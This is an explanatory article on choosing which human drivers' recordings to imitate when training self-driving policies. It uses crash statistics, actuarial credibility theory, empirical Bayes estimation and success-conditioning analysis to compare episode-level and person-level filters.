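# Choosing whose behavior to imitate by records of rare harmful events

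## Filtering demonstrations by rare harm

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of others doing a task so that it acts as they did. What it learns depends on whom the developer records. Suppose a company has driving data from many thousands of people, knows which of them have crashed, and wants its model to copy only the safe drivers. Deleting the data of everyone who has crashed would leave in most of the careless drivers, because crashes are so rare that most of them have none on record. It would also remove some careful drivers who crashed only because somebody else ran into them. The same problem arises in surgery and other skilled work where serious harm is uncommon, but driving has the best public figures.

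A demonstrator is a person or system whose recorded behavior serves as training data. A demonstration is one recorded stretch of that behavior, such as a car trip. Some recordings are much shorter, such as the one-minute segments in *comma 1M*, a public driving dataset collected from devices in users' own cars. A policy is the rule, learned or human, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

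### Why a clone picks up habits

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual objective. Training looks for the policy π that minimizes

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The policy pays a penalty whenever it gives low probability to something a demonstrator did.

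That sum does not depend on whether the trip ended well. Suppose that 30% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign and 70% stop. A policy that rolls through with probability q has an average loss of −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.3. Given enough data, the clone therefore rolls through as often as people do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that behavior cloning learns the mapping from situations to actions "without explicitly modeling the reward function". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally, which is not true of ordinary drivers.

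*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a livestreamed drive in a car running software that Tesla had trained on video from its customers' cars. At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign and rolled over the line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that in Tesla's data only 0.5% of people stop. Elon Musk said the company had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. If the 0.5% figure is anywhere near right, using only drivers with no crashes would not have removed this habit, since nearly all of them roll through stop signs too.

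Robotics offers a cleaner test, because researchers can hold the amount of data fixed. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer a robot arm remotely: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each gave 50 demonstrations per task. A policy trained by plain behavior cloning on the two best operators' data moved a can into the right bin 83% of the time, compared with 57% for one trained on the two worst operators' data. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, the success rates were 59% and 22%. Better demonstrators therefore produce better clones, at least when the differences between demonstrators are large and show in almost every demonstration, whereas differences in crash risk are harder to see.

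*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia models, which predict the moves of human chess players at a chosen level of skill. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they imitate when the models always pick their most probable move, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest model, which imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below their average in all but the fastest games. Cloning can therefore remove blunders peculiar to one person, but it keeps the habits that most people share.

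This matters for self-driving cars because their training usually starts with imitation. *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes the standard recipe as imitating on the order of hundreds of thousands of hours of logged human driving, followed by some form of fine-tuning. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), the imitation stage tends to reproduce human-level performance along with "human-style biases", and a second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards safe outcomes directly, can improve the policy beyond that. Some developers imitate human driving less directly. For *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai trained a simulator on 2.5 million minutes of driving video, then trained a smaller driving policy to match the actions the simulator outputs. The policy can still pick up human habits, since the simulator learned those actions from human driving.

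Clones also make errors that none of their demonstrators made. *Physical AI* explains that a small mistake can put the system in a situation the recordings do not cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. A developer who deletes recordings to make the system safer may delete the ones that show how to recover from such mistakes.

### Two ways to filter

There are two simple ways to use a crash record. An episode filter drops only the demonstrations that ended in harm. A person filter drops every demonstration from anyone with a harmful event on record.

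Suppose the company has 400 trips from a woman who habitually follows too closely. On one of them, the car ahead brakes hard and she hits it. The episode filter deletes that trip and keeps the other 399, on which she followed just as closely. The person filter deletes all 400. The man she hit also has a crash on record. Unless the company knows who was at fault, the person filter deletes all his trips too, though he may have driven well. A third driver tailgates as much as she does but hasn't crashed, because no car ahead has braked hard at the wrong moment. Both filters keep all of that driver's trips.

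Filtering out failed episodes is common where failures do little harm. For *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections* (2022), researchers recorded more than 30 hours of people driving through intersections in a simulator and kept only the successful episodes with good control. On real roads, such a filter would remove very little, as the crash figures below show.

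The argument for the person filter is that a crash is evidence about the driver as well as the trip. If the tailgater's habit caused her crash, her other 399 trips show the same habit, and the episode filter keeps them. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind et al., 2024) builds on this idea with a method that imitates only agents who are unlikely to cause incidents. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much one crash, or the absence of one, reveals about a driver.

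### How rare the labels are

Each driver has a true risk, which is an underlying rate of harmful events, such as crashes per million miles. The company observes only how many events occurred over the driver's exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as miles driven. The expected number of events is the true risk multiplied by the exposure, and the actual number varies around it by chance.

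That expected number is small in the US figures, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compiles from police reports. NHTSA's *Young Drivers* (2026) counts 239.8 million licensed drivers in 2024 and 10.9 million drivers in police-reported crashes, including 55,620 in fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) puts the distance driven at 3,294 billion miles, or about 13,700 miles per licensed driver. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, publishes NHTSA's split between injury and damage-only crashes. It also publishes its own estimate, which includes unreported crashes and is more than twice NHTSA's total.

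Dividing these figures gives average rates. To get from a rate to the share of drivers with a clean record, meaning no recorded harmful event in the period, takes one piece of probability theory. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur when they strike independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

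and the chance of none is e^(−μ). The second formula is easy to derive. Cut the period into n short slices, each with a chance μ/n of a crash. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − μ/n)ⁿ, and this approaches e^(−μ) as the slices get shorter. An average driver can expect 0.0456 police-reported crashes a year, or 0.137 in three years, and e^(−0.137) is 0.872. If everyone had the average risk, 87% of drivers would be clean after three years.

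| Crash severity | Drivers in crashes per 100 licensed drivers per year | Drivers in crashes per million miles | Clean after 1 year | Clean after 3 years | Clean after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 3.26 | 2.37 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 72.2% |
| Injury | 1.28 | 0.93 | 98.7% | 96.2% | 88.0% |
| Fatal | 0.023 | 0.017 | 99.98% | 99.93% | 99.77% |
| Any police-reported crash | 4.56 | 3.32 | 95.5% | 87.2% | 63.4% |

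At these rates, the average driver would have to drive for about 22 years per expected police-reported crash, 78 years per injury crash, and 4,300 years per fatal crash. The fatal rate has probably dropped a little since. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) reports NHTSA's early estimate of 36,640 road deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before.

Insurance data give rates of the same order, though they count claims per insured vehicle and so are not strictly comparable with figures per driver. For recent models, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025) reports 5.9 claims a year per 100 insured vehicles for crash damage to the insured vehicle, whoever caused it. The institute's *Property damage liability coverage* (2025) reports 2.0 per 100 for damage that at-fault drivers did to other people's property, and its *Bodily injury liability coverage*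 (2025) reports 7.9 per 1,000 for injuries to others. By the same Poisson calculation, 84% of vehicles would have no collision claims after three years, 94% would have no at-fault property claims and 98% would have no injury claims. At-fault claims are a fairer label than collision claims for a company that wants to drop only the drivers who were to blame, but they are rarer.

Rates also vary by place. Waymo (2023) compared its robotaxis with a human baseline that the reinsurer Swiss Re matched to the zip codes where they drive. The human drivers had 3.26 property damage claims and 1.11 bodily injury claims per million miles. The institute's national property figure is roughly 1.8 per million miles, if the vehicles in its data cover the average distance for a registered vehicle. City streets probably explain much of the gap. An average driver in those zip codes would have a worse claims record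 than an average driver elsewhere.

At these rates, the two filters remove very different shares of the same company's data. Suppose the company has 100,000 hours of driving, the low end of what *TerraTransfer* describes, at an average of 30 miles an hour, or three million miles in total. Over that distance, average drivers would have about ten police-reported crashes, three of them with injuries, and a one-in-twenty chance of a fatal crash. If a typical trip takes 20 minutes, the episode filter removes ten trips out of 300,000, which can hardly change what the model learns. A person filter that uses three-year crash records removes one driver in eight.

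### Noise, bias and what the policy gains

The table assumes that all drivers are equally risky, which is false but useful as a baseline because it shows how much records differ through luck alone. Among 100,000 identical drivers followed for three years, the Poisson distribution predicts about 87,200 with no crash, 11,940 with one, 820 with two and 40 with three or more. The person filter would remove about 12,800 drivers, even though they drive exactly like the ones it keeps.

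Real drivers differ in risk, so filtering for clean records does help. How much it helps depends on how noisy the label is, which is the first thing to establish. Someone with twice the average risk still has a 76% chance of three clean years. How informative a clean record is depends on how widely true risk varies between people, and insurers and licensing authorities have decades of data on that.

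Besides being noisy, the label can favor some drivers over others, which makes its errors matter more. Suppose two drivers have the same average risk per mile, but one drives 3,000 miles a year and the other 25,000. After three years, the first has a 97% chance of a clean record and the second 78%. A filter that ignores mileage therefore favors people who drive little and tends to discard those who supply the most data. Gaps in reporting can bias the label further. Collecting records from more drivers does not correct this kind of bias.

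Even a perfect label is worth using only if the clone drives more safely as a result, and the robot experiments suggest that this isn't guaranteed. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites Mandlekar and colleagues as showing that removing the lowest-quality demonstrations can significantly improve a policy. Their results for plain clones support this. On the can task, a clone of the best operators succeeded 83% of the time, and adding the worst operators' data lowered that to 76%. But on the nut task, a clone with a memory of recent steps did better with the worst operators included, 73% against 66%. Including them doubled the number of demonstrations, which seems to have outweighed their lower quality. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether existing quality scores identify the demonstrations that degrade a policy or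 only the ones that look unusual. Crash records need the same test, but it is harder to run for them because the improvement the developer hopes for is a fall in the rate of a rare event.

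## What a clean record says about a person's risk

Long before anyone trained a model on driving data, insurers worked out how much a clean record should lower their estimate of a person's risk, because they must set premiums for people who have never made a claim. The amount depends on how often events happen, how long the record runs and how much people differ in risk.

### Three groups of drivers

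*An Actuarial Note on the Credibility of Experience of a Single Private Passenger Car* (Bailey and Simon, 1959) works through an imaginary population of 250,000 drivers. Of these, 100,000 have a true risk of 0.05 claims a year, another 100,000 have 0.10, and 50,000 have 0.20, for an average of 0.10. Over three years a driver in the safest group can expect 0.15 claims, so by the Poisson formula a share e^(−0.15) of that group, or 86%, has no claims. The same calculation for the other groups gives the table below.

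| True risk (claims per year) | Drivers | Clean after 3 years | Share of all drivers | Share of clean drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 86,071 | 40% | 45.9% |
| 0.10 | 100,000 | 74,082 | 40% | 39.5% |
| 0.20 | 50,000 | 27,441 | 20% | 14.6% |
| All | 250,000 | 187,594 | 100% | 100% |

If everyone goes on driving as before, the 187,594 clean drivers will make about 17,200 claims in the fourth year, or 0.0917 each, compared with 0.1000 for the whole population. A person filter would discard 25% of the drivers, and the average risk of those left would be 8% lower than the population's. Most of the discarded drivers are not especially dangerous, since 64% come from the two safer groups. If the company could see true risk, it could cut the average by 25% by dropping only the 50,000 riskiest drivers.

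A longer clean record is better evidence of low risk, but fewer people have one. After ten years, the worst group makes up only 6.5% of clean drivers, and the average risk of clean drivers is 0.077. The filter has by then discarded 58% of the population.

### Weighing a record against the group

Actuaries combine what they know about a person with what they know about the group:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average.

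Z is the credibility of the person's record, a weight between 0 and 1. A clean driver's own record is zero, so the first term is zero and the estimate is (1 − Z) times the average. A clean record therefore puts the estimate below the average by a fraction Z, which is about 0.083 in the three-group example.

Setting Z to 1 means relying only on the record, which gives clean drivers an estimated crash rate of zero. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, because a record of no crashes is most probable when the rate is zero. Arthur Bailey, in *Credibility Procedures* (1950), called its use by an actuary "suicidal", since the insurer would charge nothing for losses that are sure to come. Setting Z to 0 ignores the record and overestimates clean drivers' risk.

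The formula came from workers' compensation insurance, where each employer has its own accident record and belongs to a class, such as machine shops. Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), reasoned that a large employer's record deserves more weight than a small one's. An employer's record also deserves more weight if the employers in its class differ widely, because an unusual record is then less likely to be luck. Whitney set the weight at z = Pn/(Pn + K), where Pn is the number of accidents expected from an employer of that size, and left the choice of K to judgment. Whitney thought fires were so rare that one property's record was "of little evidential value" in fire insurance, and serious crashes pose the same difficulty.

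Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived the best value of Z without assuming any particular distribution of risk or of claims. Call the driver's true risk λ, the group average m, and the driver's average number of events per year X, taken over N years. Luck makes X differ from λ. If luck has variance S in a single year, it has variance S/N in an average over N years. True risk varies from person to person with variance V. The error in the estimate is

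ZX + (1 − Z)m − λ = Z(X − λ) + (1 − Z)(m − λ).

The first part comes from luck in the record, and the second from treating the driver as average. The two are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is

Z²S/N + (1 − Z)²V.

Raising Z increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where ZS/N = (1 − Z)V. Solving for Z gives

Z = N/(N + K), with K = S/V.

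K is the noise variance divided by the between-person variance. A record K years long gets the same weight as the group average. In Bailey and Simon's population, the noise variance is 0.10, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and the between-person variance is 0.003, so K is 33.3 years. Three years of records give Z = 3/(3 + 33.3) = 0.083, which matches the direct count.

A company would need far more data to trust a record on its own. According to Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962), insurers often required 1,082 claims before setting a rate from new data alone. When 1,082 claims are expected, the observed number falls within 5% of that nine times in ten. An average US driver would need almost 24,000 years to have 1,082 police-reported crashes.

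A company could apply the formula to a narrower group than all drivers, such as those of the same age in the same city. People within such a group differ less, so V is smaller, K is larger and an individual's record adds less to what the company already knows. Bailey and Simon saw this pattern in Canadian insurance data.

### The discount for a clean record

The spread in risk, C, measures how much people's risks differ relative to the average. It is the variance of true risk divided by the square of its mean. If C is 1, the standard deviation of true risk equals the mean. In Bailey and Simon's population, C is 0.3.

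For Poisson events the noise variance S equals m, and by definition V equals Cm². So K is 1/(mC), and after t clean years the expected risk is

m/(1 + mtC).

A clean driver's expected risk is thus 1/(1 + mtC) of the average. Robert Bailey, in *Experience Rating Reassessed* (1961), wrote the credibility in an equivalent form, Z = Nm/(Nm + m²/σ²), where σ² is the between-person variance. Since mt is the number of events an average person would have had in the period, a clean record lowers the estimated risk more when the absence of events is more surprising and when people differ more. If everyone had the same risk, C would be zero and a clean record would earn no discount.

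Bühlmann's Z gives only the best estimate of this weighted-average form. It is exactly right if true risk follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves over positive numbers. The density of a gamma distribution at λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b and its spread is 1/a. The Poisson chance that someone with true risk λ has x events in t years is proportional to λˣ e^(−λt). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives

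λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, now with mean (a + x)/(b + t). Since a is 1/C and b is 1/(mC), a person with x events in t years has an expected risk of

m(1 + xC)/(1 + mtC).

With x = 0 this is the formula for clean drivers again.

In the model, over a short period, the filter discards a share of drivers close to mt and lowers average risk among those who remain by a share close to mtC. Each 1% of drivers discarded therefore lowers risk by about C%. In the three-group example, discarding 25% should lower risk by about 7.5%, and the exact figure is 8.3%. When events are rarer, the filter discards fewer people and reduces risk correspondingly less.

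### How many clean years would halve the risk

The expected risk falls to half the average when mtC = 1. This takes 1/(mC) years, which is the same K as before. The table applies the formula to Bailey and Simon's average claim rate and to the US crash rates from the previous section.

| Event | Average rate per driver per year | Risk after 3 clean years, relative to average, if C = 1 | Clean years to halve risk, C = 0.3 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
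|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in Bailey and Simon's example | 0.10 | 77% | 33 | 10 | 5 |
| Police-reported crash | 0.0456 | 88% | 73 | 22 | 11 |
| Injury crash | 0.0128 | 96% | 260 | 78 | 39 |
| Fatal crash | 0.00023 | 99.9% | 14,000 | 4,300 | 2,200 |

When C is 1, a driver's expected risk halves once their record has been clean for as long as an average driver takes to have one event. For police-reported crashes that is more than two decades of driving, and for fatal crashes it is longer than a lifetime.

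A value of C near 1 is plausible for claims. Robert Bailey noted that we can estimate the variance between people by subtracting the mean of their claim counts from the variance, since chance alone would make the mean and variance equal. *Simulating Posterior Distributions for Zero-Inflated Automobile Insurance Data* (2016) uses 67,856 Australian policies with a mean of 0.07275 claims and a variance of 0.07739. Dividing the difference, 0.00464, by the square of the mean gives a C of 0.88. With these values, a driver's expected risk would halve after about 16 clean years.

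In the same data, the share of clean records alone is weak evidence of how much risk varies between people. If all the policyholders had the same risk, 92.98% of them would have made no claims. If their risks varied widely, following a gamma distribution with a C of 0.88, the share would be 93.19%. The actual figure was 93.18%. The evidence about C comes from the few people with two or more claims. For 100,000 drivers observed for a year, the standard error of C would be about 0.1 for police-reported crashes. The same precision for fatal crashes would require nearly four billion drivers.

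How much a very long clean record lowers the estimate of a person's risk also depends on the shape of the risk distribution. A gamma distribution includes some people with almost no risk, so a long enough clean record can bring the estimate close to zero. In Bailey and Simon's population, the safest drivers have exactly half the average risk, so no clean record, however long, could lower the estimate by a full half. After 33 clean years, the expected risk would be down by 42%, compared with 50% under a gamma distribution. For the three-year records that a company is likely to have, the shape hardly matters.

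### Reading the discount from the counts

A company with enough drivers can estimate the risk of its clean group without knowing C or assuming a gamma distribution. It can use an empirical Bayes method, which estimates the distribution of risk from the group's own data. Herbert Robbins proposed the method in 1956 and later illustrated it with motorists' accidents. *Poisson empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables via minimum-distance methods* (2026) restates his example.

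Suppose the company records crashes for one period. A driver who can expect λ crashes in it has a chance e^(−λ) of having none and λe^(−λ) of having exactly one. Add up each chance over all drivers. The second sum divided by the first is the average of λ with each driver weighted by the chance of being clean, which is the average risk among clean drivers. So the company can estimate that risk by dividing the number of people with one crash by the number with none. *Empirical Bayes estimation* (2022) gives the general formula, in which N(y) is the number of people with y events:

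expected events in the next period = (y + 1) × N(y + 1)/N(y).

*Quasi-Bayes empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables* (2026) analyzes a standard set of one-year claim counts from a European car insurer. Of 9,461 policyholders, 7,840 made no claims, 1,317 made one and 239 made two. The formula predicts 1,317/7,840, or 0.168, claims in the next year for each policyholder with no claims, which is roughly a fifth below the overall average of about 0.21. For someone with one claim, it predicts 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363.

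That discount is much larger than the one in Bailey and Simon's example, because claims were twice as frequent and people seem to have differed more in risk. In the gamma model, the expected risk of someone with one event is 1 + C times that of someone with none over the same period. The ratio here is 2.16, which implies a C of nearly 1.2.

Robbins's formula is weak because it depends on small counts. *Empirical Bayes estimation* notes that it becomes unstable when either count is close to zero. According to *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024), it can also assign a lower risk to people with more events than to people with fewer. The estimate for people with clean records is usually the steadiest, since that group is large. But among 100,000 drivers, only about 23 would be in a fatal crash in a year, and chance alone would move the estimate up or down by a fifth.

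### Ties at zero

The person filter gives the same label to all 187,594 clean drivers in Bailey and Simon's population, and the crash records contain nothing that would distinguish the safest of them from the least safe. If the company draws 10,000 demonstrators at random from these drivers, about 1,460 will come from the group with twice the average risk.

The filter doesn't make the remaining drivers more alike, either. In the gamma model, a clean record lowers the average but leaves C unchanged. In the three-group example, C rises slightly, from 0.300 to 0.302. A developer who wants only the safest tenth of drivers will need another measure to find them.

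A crash is much more informative than a clean year. The credibility formula can be rearranged to show this:

estimate = m + (Z/t)(x − mt).

Each event adds 1 to the last bracket and each year of driving subtracts m, so at the US rate of police-reported crashes, it takes 22 years of driving to offset one crash. This is reasonable, because few drivers crash in a given year.

Some insurers have built a milder form of this asymmetry into their prices. Bühlmann (1969), in a second paper titled *Experience rating and credibility*, described a Swiss car tariff of 1963 with 22 grades. Drivers moved up three grades for each accident and down one for each year without an accident. A driver who had an accident every four years would stay within four adjacent grades. Most people crash less often than that, so they would drift toward the cheapest grades.

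A filter that keeps only people with clean records also ignores how long each record is. Suppose C is 1. A US driver with no police-reported crashes in three years of driving has an expected risk of 0.0401 a year, while a driver with one crash in 30 years has an expected risk of 0.0385. The filter keeps the first driver and discards the second, even though the second has a slightly lower expected risk. A company with records of different lengths would do better to rank people by expected risk than by whether their records are clean.

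### Regression to the mean

People chosen for an extreme record tend to have a more ordinary one afterward, even if nothing about them has changed. This regression to the mean affects both the people the filter keeps and those it discards. In Bailey and Simon's population, clean drivers go from no claims to an expected 0.0917 a year. The discarded drivers made 75,000 claims in three years, or 0.40 per person per year, but can expect only 0.125 each in the fourth. Their past claim rate is four times the average driver's, although their true risk is only 25% above average.

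Anyone who judges a selection by the drivers' later records has to allow for regression to the mean. Suppose a company recruits drivers with clean records as demonstrators, and some of them crash in the following year. The crashes don't show that being recorded made them careless. Likewise, if the company retrains the rejected drivers and their crash rate falls by two-thirds, the training may have had no effect.

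Road safety programs have the same problem when they choose the places with the most deaths. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) studied the locations New York City prioritized in its Vision Zero program. They averaged 99 deaths a year from 2009 to 2013 and had 72 in 2016, after the program began. Robbins's formula predicted a larger fall, to 52 deaths a year, even with no change in policy. The paper concludes that the formula overcorrected because it used only the death counts. Some roads are dangerous for lasting reasons, and information about the roads would have helped to identify them. Information about drivers helps in the same way, which is one reason to compare each driver with a suitable group.

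### The rule of three

A clean record can also be used to estimate how high the true risk could be. If the risk per unit of exposure is λ, the chance of no events in n units is e^(−λn). This chance drops to 5% when λn is 3.0, so a risk above 3/n would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk when n is more than 30 patients.

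For one driver, the limit is too loose to be useful. Three clean years rule out only rates above one crash a year, which is 22 times the US average. To show by this standard that a driver is no worse than average, the company would need about 900,000 clean miles, or 66 years of driving at the average mileage. For fatal crashes, it would need 177 million miles without one.

The rule gives a valid upper limit but a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that people who use the upper limit to be conservative can make worse decisions, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative". An estimate can instead start from what is known about similar cases, as in credibility theory. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare risks, because one figure may be a pessimistic limit and the other an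 ordinary estimate. For the two US drivers above, the rule gives the one with a clean record a rate of 1.0 crashes a year, while the other's record of one crash in 30 years gives 0.033. The driver with the clean record would look 30 times as dangerous, though the two have almost the same expected risk.

A worse mistake is to apply the rule to the filtered group as a whole. Bailey and Simon's clean drivers have 562,782 years of driving among them without a claim. The rule of three would put their risk below one claim in 188,000 years, but their actual risk is one claim in 11 years. The calculation fails because the company chose these people for having no claims. The rule is valid only if the years are chosen without regard to the outcome.

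### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that each person's true risk stays the same. Bühlmann called this homogeneity in time and noted that almost all actuarial work had relied on it. The assumption is unlikely to hold for long. Longley-Cook pointed out that risk changes with age, and that drivers are probably more careful for a while after an accident. If so, a crash is weaker evidence of how someone drives in the months just after it than of how they drove before. Bailey and Simon found that extra years of Canadian records added less credibility than their model predicted, and thought changing risk was a likely reason.

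If a person's risk changes over time, older years of their record are less informative about their current risk. Suppose a person's risk has a correlation of 0.9 with their risk one year later, 0.81 with their risk two years later, and so on. At the US rate of police-reported crashes and with a C of 1, an endless clean record would lower their expected risk by only about 25%, even with the best weighting of past years. If risk were stable, seven or eight clean years would lower it by that much. *Dynamic online prediction model and its application to automobile claim frequency data* (2023) notes that several newer credibility models allow for changing risk.

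The formulas in this section also count time in years, which assumes that everyone has the same exposure each year. *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from an open actuarial textbook, explains how the Bühlmann-Straub model relaxes this assumption by replacing years with exposure, so that Z becomes exposure/(exposure + K). A driver with 60,000 clean miles then earns a bigger discount than one with 6,000. A company that counts only years will favor people who drive little. It will also overestimate C, because differences in mileage make yearly crash rates vary even among people who are equally safe per mile. Part of the spread of 0.88 in the Australian claims may have come from differences in how much people drove.

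## What the filter does to the learned policy

A clean record is evidence that a driver is safer than average, but the developer wants a safer clone. A filter can make the clone safer only by changing the data it learns from, so the filter's benefit depends partly on how much the data change.

### How far the data move

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose a filter drops demonstrations that make up a share p of the data. The total probability of the dropped demonstrations falls from p to zero, and that of the rest rises from 1 − p to 1. No event can gain or lose more than p, and the event of drawing one of the dropped demonstrations loses exactly p, so the distance between the original and filtered distributions is p. Bshouty (2020) proves this standard result as a lemma in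 *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing*.

In the example of 100,000 hours of driving, p is 1/30,000 for the episode filter. If drivers roll through a stop sign on 30% of trips, the filter can change that figure by at most about 0.003 percentage points. The person filter drops about 12.8% of drivers, so it could change the figure much more, depending on how the dropped drivers differ from the rest. If the dropped drivers roll through on 40% of trips, the figure for the remaining drivers falls from 30% to 28.5%.

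A filter is also limited in how much it can promote rare good behavior. If it removes a fraction p of the demonstrations, no behavior's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − p). If only 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop, as Tesla's software chief said of its data, the person filter can raise that share to at most 0.57%, even if all of those drivers have clean records.

The episode filter can have a larger effect in emergencies. It drops the trips that end in a crash, so the mix of actions in a given situation can change by up to the share of trips reaching it that crash. Suppose half of drivers brake and half swerve when a car pulls out, and 10% of those who brake crash, compared with 30% of those who swerve. In the filtered data, 56% brake, and a clone would crash 18.75% of the time instead of 20%. But much of safe driving is avoiding emergencies, and drivers make those choices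 earlier, when a crash is still very unlikely.

### Imitating the trips that ended well

Training only on episodes that ended well is common in machine learning, especially for language models, where developers often fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls this success conditioning and works out what it optimizes. For the episode filter, success means a trip without a crash.

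Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the demonstrators take action a in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the trip ends without a crash after that action, and V(s) the average of Q over the actions they take. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successful trips is

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

A clone trained on those trips approaches π₊ as the data grow. Suppose drivers use two actions equally often, and the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 after the first and 3 in 10,000 after the second. Then Q is 0.9999 for the first and 0.9997 for the second, and V is 0.9998. The filtered policy picks the safer action with probability 0.5 × 0.9999/0.9998, or 50.005% of the time. Even with unlimited data, its crash risk falls from 2 in 10,000 to 1.9999 in 10,000, a reduction of 0.005%.

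Russo proves that π₊ is the exact solution to a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods look for the policy that improves most on the current one without moving too far from it, since estimates based on old data become unreliable when behavior changes a lot. The improvement here is a first-order estimate. It adds up, over the situations the demonstrators reach, how much the chance of success would rise if the new policy chose one action and the demonstrators then took over again. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

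χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) × (π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over actions. The theorem averages this over the situations that occur in successful trips. Developers using other trust-region methods choose the maximum distance themselves. In success conditioning the data fix it, at a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of Q across the demonstrators' actions divided by the square of its mean. It has the same form as the spread in risk, but it measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success.

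At every situation, three quantities are equal:

relative improvement = χ²(π₊, π₀) = action-influence.

The proof uses the relative advantage of action a, r(a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/V(s). Its average over the demonstrators' actions is zero, and the average of r² is the action-influence. By the formula for π₊, the ratio π₊/π₀ is 1 + r, so the chi-squared divergence is also the average of r². The relative improvement is the average of r when π₊ chooses the action, which is Σ π₀(1 + r)r = Σ π₀r + Σ π₀r². The first sum is zero and the second is the average of r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the improvement for a fixed chi-squared divergence is largest when π/π₀ − 1 is proportional to r, which proves the trust-region theorem.

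The identity implies that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. It fails only by hardly changing the policy. In Russo's example, two slot-machine arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and imitating the successes closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always pulling the better arm. In the crash example, the action-influence is about one in a hundred million.

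Russo suggests using the divergence as a diagnostic, because a developer can compute it from the filtered and unfiltered models without any new driving. If the two models choose almost the same actions, the filter has had almost no effect. For crashes, though, the expected difference is so small that random variation between training runs would probably hide it.

### Why a driver's record carries more signal than a trip

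Let p be the average chance of a crash and C the squared coefficient of variation of that chance across actions. The variance of Q is then Cp², and the identity gives a relative fall in crash risk of

pC/(1 − p).

When crashes are rare, this is close to pC, where p is the expected number of crashes per labeled unit and C is the spread in risk. In the two-action example, p is 0.0002 and C is 0.25, so pC is 0.005%.

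The same calculation applies to the person filter if the action is choosing which driver to copy and success is a clean record. Each label then covers a driver's whole record, which has thousands of times as many expected events as a single trip. The result agrees with the gamma model's discount for a clean record, which is roughly mtC over short periods. The table uses the gamma model, the US rate of police-reported crashes, and ten-mile trips. It assumes that trips differ in risk only because drivers do, so C is the same for both filters.

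| Filter | Expected crashes per labeled unit | Fall in average risk, C = 0.3 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode filter (one trip) | 0.000033 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Person filter, 1-year record | 0.046 | 1.3% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| Person filter, 3-year record | 0.137 | 3.9% | 12% | 21% |
| Person filter, 10-year record | 0.456 | 12% | 31% | 48% |

Dropping 1% of trips lowers risk by about C%, just as dropping 1% of drivers does, so the filters are about equally effective per demonstration dropped. The person filter lowers risk more overall because a single crash leads it to drop about 4,100 trips, which is what an average driver makes in three years.

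The person filter is justified only if people have stable habits. Suppose half of drivers always take the safer of the two actions above, half always take the riskier one, and each driver faces the choice 1,000 times during the record. The first group averages 0.1 crashes each and the second 0.3, so 90% and 74% of them have no crashes. Among the drivers with no crashes, 55% take the safer action, and crash risk is 5% lower than before filtering. Now suppose instead that every driver picks one of the two actions at random each time. Drivers with and without crashes then don't differ in any lasting way, and those without crashes chose the safer action 50.005% of the time, just as in the episode filter. The person filter would remove 18% of the drivers and barely lower crash risk.

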